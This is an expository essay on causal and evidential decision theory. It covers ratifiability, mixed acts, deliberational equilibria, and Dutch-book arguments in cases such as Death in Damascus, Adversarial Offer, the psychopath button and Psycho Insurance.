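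Halpern's proof uses a fixed-point theorem and closely follows the proof that games have equilibria, but the idea is simple when there are two options. Let x be the chance that the device keeps the man in Damascus. When x is 1, he expects Death in Damascus and prefers Aleppo, and when x is 0, he prefers Damascus. His beliefs change smoothly as x changes, so at some value in between he finds the cities equally good. Using a device with that setting is as good as choosing either city.

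In the version with the mother, if Death never errs, every option is worth −47.5 when the chance of staying is 52.5%. Harper recommends an even chance here too, since it guarantees −47.5 wherever Death goes. The two probabilities differ because Harper treats Death as an opponent in a game who responds to any bias in the coin by going to the likelier city.

Harper also uses mixed acts to answer Richter. In one of Richter's examples, you and a partner who thinks as you do must each choose A or B. You get 10 if you both choose A, 100 if you choose differently and −1,000 if you both choose B. Richter thinks you should choose A. That choice is not ratifiable, because if your partner chose A, you would get 100 by choosing B. But using a device that selects A about 92.4% of the time is ratifiable. If your partner uses a device with the same setting, you average 16.8, more than the 10 you would each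 get if you both simply chose A.

But tossing the coin only ties with going to either city in expected utility. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard finds this strange, because if a mixed act is rational by its expected utility, then so is every option it might select, and so is any other lottery over those options. Ratifiability does give the man a reason to prefer the coin, since the tie lasts only while he expects to toss it. If he came to believe that he would simply stay in Damascus, he would also expect Death to be there.

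Tossing a coin helps only if Death cannot foresee the result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) describes a man who uses a mental coin that seems random to him but not to Death. He stays in Damascus about half the time and flees otherwise, but he always dies.

### The seller's reply to the coin

In Adversarial Offer, the buyer pays $1 for a box that contains $3 only if the seller, who is right 75% of the time, did not expect him to take it. Without a coin, none of his options is ratifiable:

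| What he believes he will do | Value of B1 | Value of B2 | Value of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | $1.25 or more | $0 |
| Buy B2 | $1.25 or more | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Refuse | $1.25 or more | $1.25 or more | $0 |

Suppose the buyer can choose between the boxes by tossing a fair coin whose outcome the seller cannot predict. If she expects him to take one of the boxes and fills the other, he averages 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, at her expense. Each box is also worth $0.50 to him when he expects to toss the coin, so tossing it is ratifiable, and Oesterheld and Conitzer agree that it is the only ratifiable option. He will also refuse Monday's offer, since he expects to make money on Tuesday and so will not pay $0.20 to stay away.

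Ordinary CDT does not guarantee this result, because a tiny difference between the boxes can settle the choice. If B1 always held an extra cent, a buyer who otherwise thought the boxes equally promising would take B1, and the seller could foresee that. Ratifiability would require the buyer to use a slightly biased randomising device instead. If the seller's only mistakes are to expect the wrong box, the device should select B1 about 50.3% of the time.

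The seller can adapt, though. She may be unable to predict how a coin will land, but she could predict a decision to toss one as well as any other decision. Suppose that she leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a toss, and that these predictions are also 75% accurate. A buyer who believes that he will toss then gives each box at most a 25% chance of holding money. Buying is worth at most −$0.25, so he would rather refuse. If he believes that he will refuse, he would rather buy. No option is now ratifiable, because the decision to toss is evidence about what the boxes contain, and Halpern's conditions rule out such evidence.

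This does not guarantee the seller a profit, because the buyer no longer knows that at least one box is full. Let t be his probability that she expected a toss. The chances of money in the two boxes add up to at least 1 − t, so at least one box has a chance of (1 − t)/2 or more. A $1 box that may hold $3 is worth buying only if its chance of holding the money exceeds one third, and one of the boxes is certain to meet this condition only if t is below one third. If t is higher, refusing both boxes may be the best choice under CDT.

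Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the seller could raise the prize to overcome his suspicion. If t is one half, for example, one box has at least a 25% chance of holding money, so with a $10 prize he values that box at $2.50 or more. A seller who is 99% accurate would pay out at most 10 cents on average to a buyer who took a box outright. But she would have to know how suspicious he was as well as what he would do.

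She could also fill the boxes as usual but empty them if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing a coin to choose a box then causes him to lose his dollar, so even CDT ranks it below refusing. His remaining options are those in the table, and none is ratifiable. This version is worse for an ordinary causalist than the one in which the seller only predicts the toss, because at least one box is full unless he tosses. The original proof therefore applies again, and CDT tells him to buy a box without tossing, at an average loss.

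A defender of ratifiability could answer that the buyer should always be able to randomise without anyone seeing or foreseeing it. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that someone who insists on this might as well declare predictor cases impossible or irrelevant.

### A coin that costs a little

Charging for the coin is enough to undo Harper's remedy, even if nobody punishes its use. Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" uses this idea in a counterexample to CDT. A merchant offers the man in Damascus the result of a fair coin toss for a small fee, say 1 on Harper's scale. Death can foresee whether the man will accept but not how the coin will land.

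EDT scores the coin at −51 and each city at −99, so it recommends the coin, and would do so for any fee below 49. For CDT, let q be the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus:

- Stay: −100 × q
- Leave: −100 × (1 − q)
- Toss the coin: −51

Whatever the man believes, the values of staying and leaving sum to −100, so at least one of them is −50 or higher. So CDT ranks at least one city above paying to toss the coin, even though the coin would save his life half the time. Requiring ratifiability does not help, because if he believes that he will toss, he values each city at −50 and would rather keep the fee.

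In *On Dicing with Death*, Lu argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains how Death can predict people so well but not a coin toss. Lu doubts that using the coin would still seem clearly right once this was explained, and thinks causalists can perhaps accept CDT's advice. But those who rely on Harper's mixed acts can't easily object to Death's limited powers, because Harper assumes the same limitation.

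Schwarz's reply, also called *Dicing with death*, asks whether Death can foresee what an undecided person will end up doing. A causalist cannot settle on either city, so he remains torn between them until something tips the balance. To him this works like a coin toss, and it is free. If Death never errs about what can be foreseen, the average results on Harper's scale are:

| What Death can foresee | Causalist who stays undecided | Evidentialist |
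| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | −50 | −51 |
| Only the coin | −50 | −100 |
| Only how indecision ends | −100 | −51 |
| Both | −100 | −100 |

EDT does better than CDT only if Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin lands. Schwarz argues that CDT does not recommend indecision in that case either, since an undecided man is sure to meet Death and would prefer any definite option. Neither a choice nor a state of indecision is stable.

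Schwarz admits this is awkward, but denies that it shows the coin to be rational. Suppose the merchant's price is both of the man's arms. If the man is confident that he will toss, he thinks that riding straight to Aleppo would give him the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Perhaps people favour the coin because they see that neither city is a rational choice and assume that some option must be. The example makes the coin less attractive, but a man who acts on this reasoning and rides to Aleppo will find Death waiting there.

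### When nothing is ratifiable

Ratifiability forbids choices that the agent would regret as soon as he made them, before seeing the results. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes a strong and a weak form. The strong form rules out every option the agent knows he will regret choosing. The weak form rules out such an option only if he has an alternative he would not regret. If the buyer can toss a coin at no cost and the seller cannot predict the result, both forms require him to use it. If he has no such coin, the strong form forbids buying B1, buying B2 and refusing, although he must do one of these. The weak form permits all three, including the purchases on which the seller profits.

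Even the weak form can be costly. Harper discusses a game, devised by Skyrms, in which you choose one of three shells and keep what is under it. An excellent predictor has arranged the money:

| | Forecast: shell 1 | Forecast: shell 2 | Forecast: shell 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choose shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Choose shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

If you expect to choose shell 2, shell 3 looks better, and vice versa. The only ratifiable shell is shell 1, which pays ten cents. Harper answers that it is also ratifiable to use a device that selects shell 2 two thirds of the time and shell 3 otherwise, which pays about $73 on average. But a player without such a device must take the ten cents, even though either of the other shells would almost certainly pay at least $10.

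Harper calls cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological" and is content for CDT to give no advice in them. Halpern objects that a charge for randomising is not strange, because choosing at random takes mental effort. A theory that gives no advice is also little use to a buyer whom the seller has deliberately put in this position.

Skyrms says that an agent who foresees that no option will be ratifiable may as well choose the one with the highest current causal expected utility and accept the regret. Halpern would follow ordinary CDT in any case. On either view, a buyer without a usable coin goes back to buying boxes at a loss.

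Another possibility, which Schwarz mentions, is to rank the unstable options by how good each would look to someone who had settled on it. By this measure, the coin is the best option in Ahmed's case. In Adversarial Offer, refusing scores $0 and buying either box scores −$0.25, so the buyer refuses and the seller earns nothing. But as Skyrms's observation about the formula implies, this measure is EDT's score, so the resulting rule is to choose a ratifiable option if there is one and otherwise follow EDT.

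That rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but adding a small side bet can change the recommendation. Suppose that anyone who takes both boxes may also accept a bet that pays $10 if the predictor forecast "both boxes, no bet" and loses $10 otherwise. The predictor is 99% accurate about all three options, and the agent has no coin with which to randomize his choice. If he expects to decline the bet, accepting it looks better, and if he expects to accept it, declining looks better. Taking one box fails the test as before. Since no option is ratifiable, the rule defaults to EDT and recommends taking one box, although taking both boxes without the bet still pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor did.

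A causalist could prevent this by first discarding any option that is worse than some other option in every state. But this would fail if there were even a tiny chance of a state in which taking one box paid slightly more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Borchert and Spencer argue more generally that solutions to unstable cases are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

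## The psychopath button: deliberating until beliefs settle

In Death in Damascus, the man risks death in either city. Andy Egan's 2007 paper "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory" contains an unstable choice in which one option is perfectly safe. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He is quite sure that he is not a psychopath and that only a psychopath would press such a button.

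Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, puts numbers on the case:

| | Paul is a psychopath | Paul is not a psychopath |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0 |

Paul starts out thinking it 1% likely that he is a psychopath. On learning that he had pressed the button, he would think it 90% likely, and on learning that he had refrained, he would rule it out. Pressing does not turn anyone into a psychopath, so CDT uses the 1%:

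- Press: 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9
- Refrain: 0

EDT uses the 90%, which makes pressing worth −89, and so it recommends refraining.

Paul's own character takes the place of a predictor in this story, since it is settled before he chooses and his choice is evidence about it, and nobody takes anyone's money. Egan reported that he and the people he asked found it clearly irrational to press. He argued that CDT must be wrong because it recommends an act that the agent confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. This objection is more awkward for causalists than the objection that one-boxers end up richer, because it concerns what the act would cause. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem never expects taking the extra $1,000 to make things worse, but if Paul presses, he should expect the button to kill him. But Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that such examples add nothing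 to whatever case Newcomb's problem already makes against CDT.

### An inclination as evidence

The figure of 8.9 depends on Paul expecting not to press. If he gives himself a 1% chance of being a psychopath, and this would rise to 90% if he pressed and fall to zero if he didn't, he must think he is only about 1.1% likely to press. But he has just worked out that CDT favours pressing, so if he knows that he follows CDT, 1.1% is far too low. In *CDT for reflective agents*, Schwarz doubts that a rational person could be in Paul's position, because someone who knew that he was rational and that pressing was rational would expect to press, and so could not be confident that he was sane.

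Brian Skyrms built a theory of deliberation on this kind of feedback in his 1990 book *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes the feedback as a loop. The agent's leaning towards an act changes his probabilities for the states, the new probabilities change the expected utilities of his options, and the new utilities change his leaning. An agent who knows this and thinks that repeating the loop might change his decision has a reason not to act on his first calculation.

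For Paul, let p be the probability that he will press. His probability of being a psychopath is then 0.9 × p, and the causal expected utility of pressing is:

- U(press) = −100 × 0.9p + 10 × (1 − 0.9p) = 10 − 99p

He also needs a rule for changing p. Skyrms compares each act with the status quo, which is the average value of the options weighted by how likely the agent thinks he is to take each. For Paul this is p × U(press), as refraining is worth nothing. Let G(A) be the amount by which act A beats the status quo, or zero if it does not. One of Skyrms's rules is:

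- New P(A) = (k × P(A) + G(A)) / (k + the sum of G over all the acts)

The number k measures caution, and a larger k means smaller steps. *Deliberation Dynamics*, an online simulator of Skyrms's theory, uses a rule of this kind, called Nash dynamics.

Suppose that k is 100. At the start, pressing is worth 8.9 and the status quo about 0.1, so G(press) is about 8.8. The new probability of pressing is (1.11 + 8.80) / 108.80, or about 9.1%. Further steps give:

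| | Probability of pressing | Probability of being a psychopath | Value of pressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1.1% | 1.0% | 8.90 |
| After one step | 9.1% | 8.2% | 0.98 |
| After two steps | 9.9% | 8.9% | 0.19 |
| After three steps | 10.06% | 9.06% | 0.04 |
| In the limit | 10.10% | 9.09% | 0 |

As Paul keeps deliberating, his probability that he will press approaches 10/99, or about 10.1%, and his probability that he is a psychopath approaches 1/11. At those values pressing and refraining are equally good, so further deliberation gives him no reason to change his beliefs about what he will do. This state is a deliberative equilibrium. If Paul had started out certain that he would press, his probability of pressing would have fallen to 53% after one step and then continued down towards 10.1%. If he were less cautious, with k at 50, it would jump from 1.1% to 16%, at which point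 pressing would be worth −5.8 and the probability would start to fall.

The exact rule matters little here. Skyrms requires only that it "seek the good", which Pacuit, in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, spells out as two conditions. The rule may raise the probability of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and it must raise the total probability of all such acts. In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who follows such a rule becomes nearly certain that he will take both boxes, because nothing he comes to believe while deliberating makes taking one box look better.

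Arntzenius shows that an equilibrium always exists if the agent has finitely many acts and states to consider and updates his beliefs by a continuous rule, meaning that small changes in his current beliefs produce only small changes in his updated beliefs. The proof does not cover a predictor who pays only agents whose final beliefs leave some doubt about what they will do, because the payment would change abruptly when the agent became certain. Arntzenius thinks no such predictor could exist, since physical processes are probably continuous.

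### Does CDT still favour pressing?

If CDT applies only when beliefs have settled, it no longer recommends pressing over refraining. Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) argues that causalists are still committed to preferring the button to doing nothing. In his example, a second button also kills all psychopaths, but pressing it costs a small fee and is no evidence that the presser is a psychopath. Paul, who is almost sure that he is not a psychopath, should prefer this button to doing nothing. If he can choose only between the two buttons, the original is better by the amount of the fee whether or not he is a psychopath, so a causalist must choose it, just as causalists take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the original button is better than the second, and the second is better than doing nothing, then the original must be better than doing nothing.

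Schwarz replies that the value of pressing the original button depends on Paul's other options. When Paul must press one of the two buttons, he becomes confident that he will press the original and so that he is a psychopath. On Arntzenius's numbers, with a fee of 1, he then values the original at −89 and the costly one at −90. When doing nothing is an option, he is much less confident that he will press, and the value of pressing settles at 0. Ahmed's chain of comparisons needs Paul's beliefs about himself to stay the same throughout, but they change with his options.

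This reply seems right but incomplete, because it leaves Paul with two options that look equally good, one of which will probably kill him if he takes it. Defenders of CDT disagree about what he should do next.

### Regret, evidence and just picking

Arntzenius holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting his decision. If Paul decides to press, he will come to value pressing at −89 and wish he had decided to refrain. If he decides to refrain, he will be sure that he is not a psychopath, value pressing at 10, and wish he had decided to press. The equilibrium is the only state he will not want to leave. Arntzenius calls this state a mixed decision and holds that a rational person must be in it.

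Arntzenius tentatively holds that a person makes a mixed decision by ending deliberation with particular probabilities for their own acts. Decision theory would then evaluate these probabilities rather than the acts themselves, which he admits is odd. He does not mean deciding by a coin toss, as Harper's man in Damascus did, because people do not carry adjustable chance devices in their heads, and giving Paul one would add options that he did not have.

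Ahmed also finds it odd that Paul could be indifferent between pressing and refraining, yet 90% sure that he will refrain. Paul seems to be forecasting his behaviour instead of choosing it. Schwarz compares him to someone facing two equally good stacks of hay, who can resolve to take the left one and be confident that he will, while still thinking the right one just as good. But that person is confident because he has resolved to do something, and Paul has resolved nothing. Schwarz also suggests that agents in unstable problems may have only a reduced kind of agency, in which they control how strongly they lean towards each option and a process below conscious reasoning settles which one they take.

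James Joyce reaches the same beliefs by a different argument in his 2012 paper "Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory". He holds that people should use all their free evidence before they choose, including the evidence that Paul's own deliberation gives him. Paul thinks of himself as someone who maximises causal expected utility. At the start, pressing would maximise it, yet he is almost 99% sure that he will not press. His beliefs about himself do not fit together until the two options have the same value. Joyce holds that Paul may then choose either option. Both would give him grounds for regret, so foreseeable regret cannot count against one in particular. Joyce suggests that the feeling that pressing is wrong may come from the way the story is framed, or from people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

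Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, thinks CDT needs neither addition. His "Simple Response" concerns another of Egan's examples. Mary is considering whether to shoot her rival. Hitting him is worth 10 to her, missing −10 and not shooting 0. She believes she would hit, but she knows that a brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim, so that most people who shoot miss. At first CDT favours shooting. As she becomes more inclined to shoot, she comes to think she has the lesion, and then CDT favours not shooting.

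Armendt argues that Egan took advice suited to Mary's first beliefs and applied it after those beliefs had changed. CDT always uses the agent's current beliefs, and it never favours an act that she expects, on those beliefs, to turn out worse. He explains the feeling that Mary should not shoot by saying that people take one step of deliberation and stop. One more step would lead her to think that, as someone who holds back, she probably does not have the lesion and would probably hit her target if she shot.

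On Armendt's view, Mary need not reach an equilibrium. Deliberation takes time, and she may get tired or have to act first. The rational act is then whichever looks best when she stops. The exact equilibrium is also hard to work out in all but the simplest problems, so he suggests that an agent who notices her reasoning going in circles can infer that it would end in a tie, and should just pick. He thinks that Arntzenius and Joyce could accept this too, and that the three views differ little in practice.

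None of the three rules out pressing. Bales (2018), in *Intentions and instability*, counts this against Arntzenius and Joyce, and offers a defence on which the agent ends up refraining. On his view, the options that CDT evaluates are intentions. An intention stays in place unless the agent reconsiders it, and Bales thinks it rational to reconsider when much more is at stake than when the agent formed it. If Paul intends to press, he comes to believe that his life is at stake, so he reconsiders and decides to refrain. He then stands to lose only the modest benefit of a world without psychopaths. This is much less than was at stake when he decided to refrain, so he does not reconsider again.

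Bales's solution gives the answer most people want. But it depends on Paul having far more to lose by pressing than by refraining, and someone designing a problem to exploit him could even out the stakes.

### Plommer's objection to mixed decisions

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, accepts that Paul's beliefs should settle where Arntzenius and Joyce say, but argues that they miscalculate the value of a mixed decision. In his example, an animal shelter tosses a fair coin to decide whether to send you two cats or two dogs, named Tom and Tim. A friend offers you a $100 bet on Tim's species. A bet on either species would be fair, but the friend requires you to bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog. You are now certain to lose $100. Averaging the values of the two fair bets gives zero, which is wrong because the animals' species determines both which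 bet you make and whether you win it.

Paul's mixed decision has the same fault. At the equilibrium, pressing and refraining are each worth 0, and their average is 0 too. But in the cases where Paul actually ends up pressing, he is 90% likely to be a psychopath, and pressing is worth −89. The state he is in is therefore worth:

- (10/99) × (−89) + (89/99) × 0 ≈ −9

Plommer, who uses slightly different probabilities, gets about −4.3. Either way, the mixed decision is worse than both of the acts it mixes, so someone in that state would rather press for certain or refrain for certain. The one decision that Arntzenius thought Paul could make without regret is therefore not ratifiable.

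A defender might answer that, once Paul is undecided, whatever finally settles his choice has nothing to do with his mental health. Plommer points out that this would change the case. An undecided Paul who learned that he had pressed would then still think it only 1/11 likely that he was a psychopath, but the story requires 90%. The objection doesn't apply to Harper's coin, because Death can foresee that the man will toss it but not how it will land.

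Arntzenius could also say that a mixed decision is a state of belief, not an option, so it makes no sense to compare its value with that of pressing. But this weakens his case for mixed decisions, which was that they spare Paul from regret. Paul eventually either presses or does not, and if he finds himself pressing, he will wish he were doing something else.

Plommer tentatively sides with Joyce. On this view, Paul may press or refrain, but he may not mix. No decision of any kind is ratifiable, so rationality cannot require a ratifiable one. Plommer admits that this does not explain how Paul could settle on an act, because each one looks worse as soon as he expects to do it.

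### The seller at even odds

Suppose that the buyer in Adversarial Offer lets his beliefs settle first, and that the seller, who is right 75% of the time, errs only by expecting the wrong box. If he is 80% inclined to buy B1 and 20% inclined to buy B2, then:

- B1: (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) × $3 − $1 = $0.05
- B2: (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25) × $3 − $1 = $0.95

He therefore shifts towards B2 and settles only at even odds, where each box has a 50% chance of holding the money and is worth $0.50 more than its price. If the seller sometimes wrongly expects him to refuse, both boxes are full more often, so each is worth more.

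Deliberation made Paul about 90% sure that he would take the safe option, but it makes the buyer certain that he will not take his, which is to refuse both boxes. Whatever the buyer believes, at least one box is worth $0.50 more than refusing, so no equilibrium gives refusing any probability. He remains unsure only about which box he will buy.

The result then depends on how much the seller can foresee. If she can foresee only that he will be evenly torn, she has to guess, and he makes $0.50 on average. But if she can also foresee which box he will end up with, and is right 75% of the time, he finds money in it only 25% of the time and loses $0.25 on average. With a $3 prize, she makes a profit if she correctly predicts more than two thirds of these picks.

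Plommer's point makes this loss harder to explain away. A causalist who pays $0.20 on Monday to avoid Tuesday's offer has at least changed his valuation overnight. At even odds, though, the buyer thinks at the same moment that B1 and B2 would each earn him $0.50 on average and that he will lose $0.25 on average by buying one of them. These beliefs are consistent, because he thinks each box is 50% likely to be empty, but 75% likely if he takes it. But CDT evaluates his options using only the 50%, while he forecasts his own result using the 75%.

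A buyer who follows Joyce's and Armendt's advice to pick either option therefore still loses money, even though his choice maximises causal expected utility. Cutting deliberation short, which Armendt allows, does not protect him either. A buyer who stops while 80% inclined towards B1 will buy B2, and a seller who can foresee where he will stop will usually have left B2 empty.

Bales's rule of reconsidering only when the stakes rise does not protect the agent either. If he intends to buy B1, he comes to think that B2 would be $1.50 better, and if he switches to B2, he thinks the same of B1. The stakes are no higher after the switch than when he made it, so the rule allows him to stick with B2 and buy it. An intention to refuse would be less stable, because he would think he was passing up at least $1.25.

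Schwarz advises the buyer to remain undecided and has an answer that the others lack, because he denies that the buyer may choose either box. In a discussion below his post *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, he distinguishes choosing an act, which means forming an intention to perform it, from merely performing it. The buyer cannot rationally form an intention to buy either box, but something other than reasoning will eventually tip him towards one, and he will buy it without having chosen to.

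This works well unless the seller can predict what will finally decide the buyer's choice. If she can, remaining undecided is worth −$0.25 to him. He would then prefer any other option, including refusing, so indecision is no more stable than a choice.

Schwarz has the intuition that refusing is still better than buying. That would end the exploitation, but a causalist needs a principle other than EDT's score to support it. Schwarz also considers the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option here. He does not think this would be very damaging to CDT, even if the buyer then paid the $0.20 on Monday, because CDT would not have permitted the purchase that made the payment sensible.

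This reply answers the charge that the buyer loses money by following CDT's advice. But it does little to help the buyer, because he will lose the same amount if he happens to take a box, and CDT gives him no reason not to.

### More than one equilibrium

With the hostile seller, the buyer has too few stable options. In other problems an agent has several. Suppose that a friendly predictor gives away one of two boxes. She has put $3 in B1 if she expected the agent to take B1, or $5 in B2 if she expected him to take B2, and she is right 75% of the time:

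| What he believes he will do | Value of B1 | Value of B2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take B1 | $2.25 | $1.25 |
| Take B2 | $0.75 | $3.75 |

Both options are ratifiable. Under a rule like Skyrms's, which one the agent settles on depends on his initial inclinations. If he begins more than 75% inclined towards B1, deliberation will lead him to B1, and if he begins less inclined than that, it will lead him to B2.

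Schwarz defines two versions of CDT that treat such cases differently. Permissive CDT allows any ratifiable option, so the agent may take either box. Best-equilibrium CDT allows only the ratifiable option with the highest expected utility given that the agent chooses it, so the agent must take B2. Schwarz prefers best-equilibrium CDT, and Arntzenius builds a similar requirement into his theory.

The preference for the best equilibrium is hard to justify in purely causal terms, natural as it is. An agent who is sure that he will take B1 values switching to B2 at only $1.25, which is $1 less than he expects from B1, so CDT's own formula gives him no reason to switch. The reason to favour B2 is that choosing it would be a sign that the predictor had put out the larger prize. Schwarz accepts this, and says that a better equilibrium is better because it carries better news about one's options.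 Best-equilibrium CDT thus uses EDT's score to choose among the options that pass the causal test. In Newcomb's problem, this makes no difference, because only taking both boxes passes. With the hostile seller, neither version allows the buyer to choose B1, B2 or refusal.

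## Psycho Insurance: a second bet on whether you were predicted

With the friendly predictor, an agent who settles on the worse equilibrium gets $3 when he might have had $5. In a case called Psycho Insurance, settling on the worse equilibrium guarantees a loss. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, Ahmed uses this case to argue that causalists are open to a diachronic Dutch book.

A player can press a button or leave it alone, which pays nothing. Pressing pays $1 if a predictor forecast that he would not press, and costs him $1 if she forecast that he would. After choosing, but before he learns the result, he may bet that her forecast was right. The bet pays $0.50 if it was and costs $1.50 if it was not. The player knows all the rules and is highly confident that she is accurate. He has four possible plans:

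| | Forecast: press | Forecast: not press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Press and bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Press, don't bet | −$1 | +$1 |
| Don't press, bet | −$1.50 | +$0.50 |
| Don't press, don't bet | $0 | $0 |

Pressing is in effect a bet that the prediction was wrong. Someone who presses and then bets that it was right has bet on both sides, at odds that guarantee him a loss of $0.50 whatever the predictor did. He could have done neither and kept his money. In the Dutch book with the Monday offer, the buyer pays to avoid a later choice, but here the loss comes from the two bets themselves.

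The second bet is worth taking for anyone more than 75% confident in the forecast. The player expects to be that confident whichever act he has performed, so he can foresee at the first stage that he will bet. Let q be his probability that the predictor forecast "press". Counting the later bet, the causal expected utilities are:

- Press: −$0.50
- Don't press: q × (−$1.50) + (1 − q) × $0.50 = $0.50 − $2q

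If q is above one half, pressing is better, so Ahmed concludes that CDT tells the player to press and then to bet, for a certain loss of $0.50. EDT tells him not to press and then to bet, which will probably earn him $0.50. A causalist may point out that this plan is $0.50 worse than pressing without betting, whatever the forecast. This is the familiar complaint against one-boxers, though, and the evidentialist at least expects to make money.

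### Three equilibria

Schwarz replies in *A dutch book against CDT?* that it matters when the player has this probability. If q is above one half only when the player starts to deliberate, it may change before he acts. Schwarz says elsewhere that he knows of nobody who defends a version of CDT that relies on beliefs from before deliberation, and he suggests calling that version "strawman CDT".

Suppose that the predictor almost never errs and can foresee what the player will do even if he remains undecided. Without the second bet, neither act would be stable, because a player who expected to press would rather not, and vice versa. The bet rewards him for doing what she forecast, and there now seem to be three equilibria:

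| What he believes he will do | Value of pressing | Value of not pressing | What he expects to end up with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Press | −$0.50 | −$1.50 | −$0.50 |
| Not press | −$0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Either, at even odds | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | $0 |

The undecided player expects to do better than either act seems to offer him. He values not pressing at −$0.50 because he thinks it 50% likely that the predictor forecast that he would press. But if he does not press, she will almost certainly have foreseen it, and he will gain $0.50. Plommer found the reverse in Paul's case, where being undecided was worse than either act.

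Best-equilibrium CDT requires the player not to press. He then takes the bet and gains $0.50, just as an evidentialist would. Permissive CDT seems to allow him to press as well, and so to accept a loss he can foresee. Schwarz counts this as a reason to prefer best-equilibrium CDT.

Deliberation alone does not give this result. Suppose the player starts out 70% inclined to press. Not pressing is then worth $0.50 − $1.40 = −$0.90, less than the −$0.50 for pressing, so under a rule like Skyrms's he becomes more and more inclined to press until he is sure of it. The same happens to a player who starts out only 51% inclined to press, so being undecided offers little protection. If time runs out while the player is still at 70%, Armendt's advice to do whatever looks best at that point also leads him to press.

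Schwarz says that the player should instead end up nearly certain that he will not press. If he is convinced that not pressing is the right choice, and knows that he is rational, he will expect not to press and so expect the predictor to have foreseen this. This reasoning is sound, but he can use it only if he already accepts that the best equilibrium is the right one. The causal formula would not lead him to that equilibrium from 70%. Psycho Insurance therefore supports deliberational CDT only with that extra requirement, though it gives causalists a practical reason to add it.

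Related work supports the ratifiability test itself. Looking at free evidence can be a bad sign about the world, in which case both ordinary CDT and EDT may forbid it. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023) argues in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* that, under plausible assumptions, a minimal version of CDT with a ratifiability requirement does better than ordinary CDT in such problems.

### After an act he did not expect

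Schwarz also doubts that the losing equilibrium is real. It is stable only if a player who is sure he will press thinks not pressing would be worse. The −$1.50 in the table assumes that, if he didn't press, he would still bet that the forecast was right. Whether he would do so depends on what he would then believe.

He might reason that the predictor is nearly always right, so she must have foreseen that he would not press. He would then bet and lose $1.50. Or he might keep his present belief that she predicted "press", conclude that he had proved her wrong, and decline the bet. He would then end up with $0, which is better than the $0.50 loss he expects from pressing. In that case, pressing is not ratifiable, and even permissive CDT forbids it.

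The same question arises in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer is confident that the opaque box is empty. If he had taken only that box, would he have expected to find $1 million in it, or would he have knowingly taken an empty box? Schwarz finds the second answer defensible, though not obvious. He supports it by imagining someone who enjoys finding out that he was wrong and values the experience at $2,000. If this person would have confidently expected $1 million, taking only the empty box would have given him a surprise worth $2,000 to him. That is more than the $1,000 he gets from taking both boxes, so he could not rationally take both.

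Schwarz applies this answer only to the losing equilibrium, but it undermines the winning one too. A player who is sure that he will not press believes that the predictor foresaw this. If he would keep that belief after pressing, he would collect $1 from the button and decline the bet:

| | If he would still trust the forecast | If he would think he had proved it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sure of pressing (−$0.50): value of not pressing | −$1.50 | $0 |
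| Sure of not pressing ($0.50): value of pressing | −$0.50 | $1 |

In the right-hand column, the alternative is better in both rows, so neither act is ratifiable and the player can only remain undecided. If he ends up pressing, he will believe that the predictor foresaw it, take the bet and lose $0.50 for certain. If he ends up not pressing, he gains $0.50 with a perfect predictor, so he breaks even on average. If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, his average gain from not pressing falls to $0.30, and he loses an average of $0.10 a game overall.

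So the answer that saves permissive CDT from the losing equilibrium also removes the winning equilibrium that best-equilibrium CDT relies on. The player can be sure of his $0.50 only if he would have trusted the forecast even after doing what he was sure he would not do.

Ahmed also charges that CDT is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it approves a plan at the outset and rejects part of it later. For each of the two plans that include the bet, some other plan is better whatever the forecast, so it seems a causalist should plan not to bet, yet he will bet when the time comes. Schwarz replies that none of the four plans is ratifiable. For example, a player who was sure that he would neither press nor bet would rather press, for $1. If the predictor can foresee how his indecision will end, the only stable state is to be torn between the two plans that include the bet, and he then bets.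 If she cannot foresee this, the stable state is to be torn between the two plans without the bet. But a player who takes the stages one at a time can still decide not to press and then bet, so there is some mismatch between plan and action, though Schwarz does not think it serious.

This kind of inconsistency may not count against CDT in particular, though that does not excuse a guaranteed loss. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind such charges create similar trouble for every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates.

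### Adding bets to other problems

Abram Demski argues that a bookmaker can exploit causalists in many other problems by adding small bets. His early note, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, concerns acts that CDT and EDT score differently.

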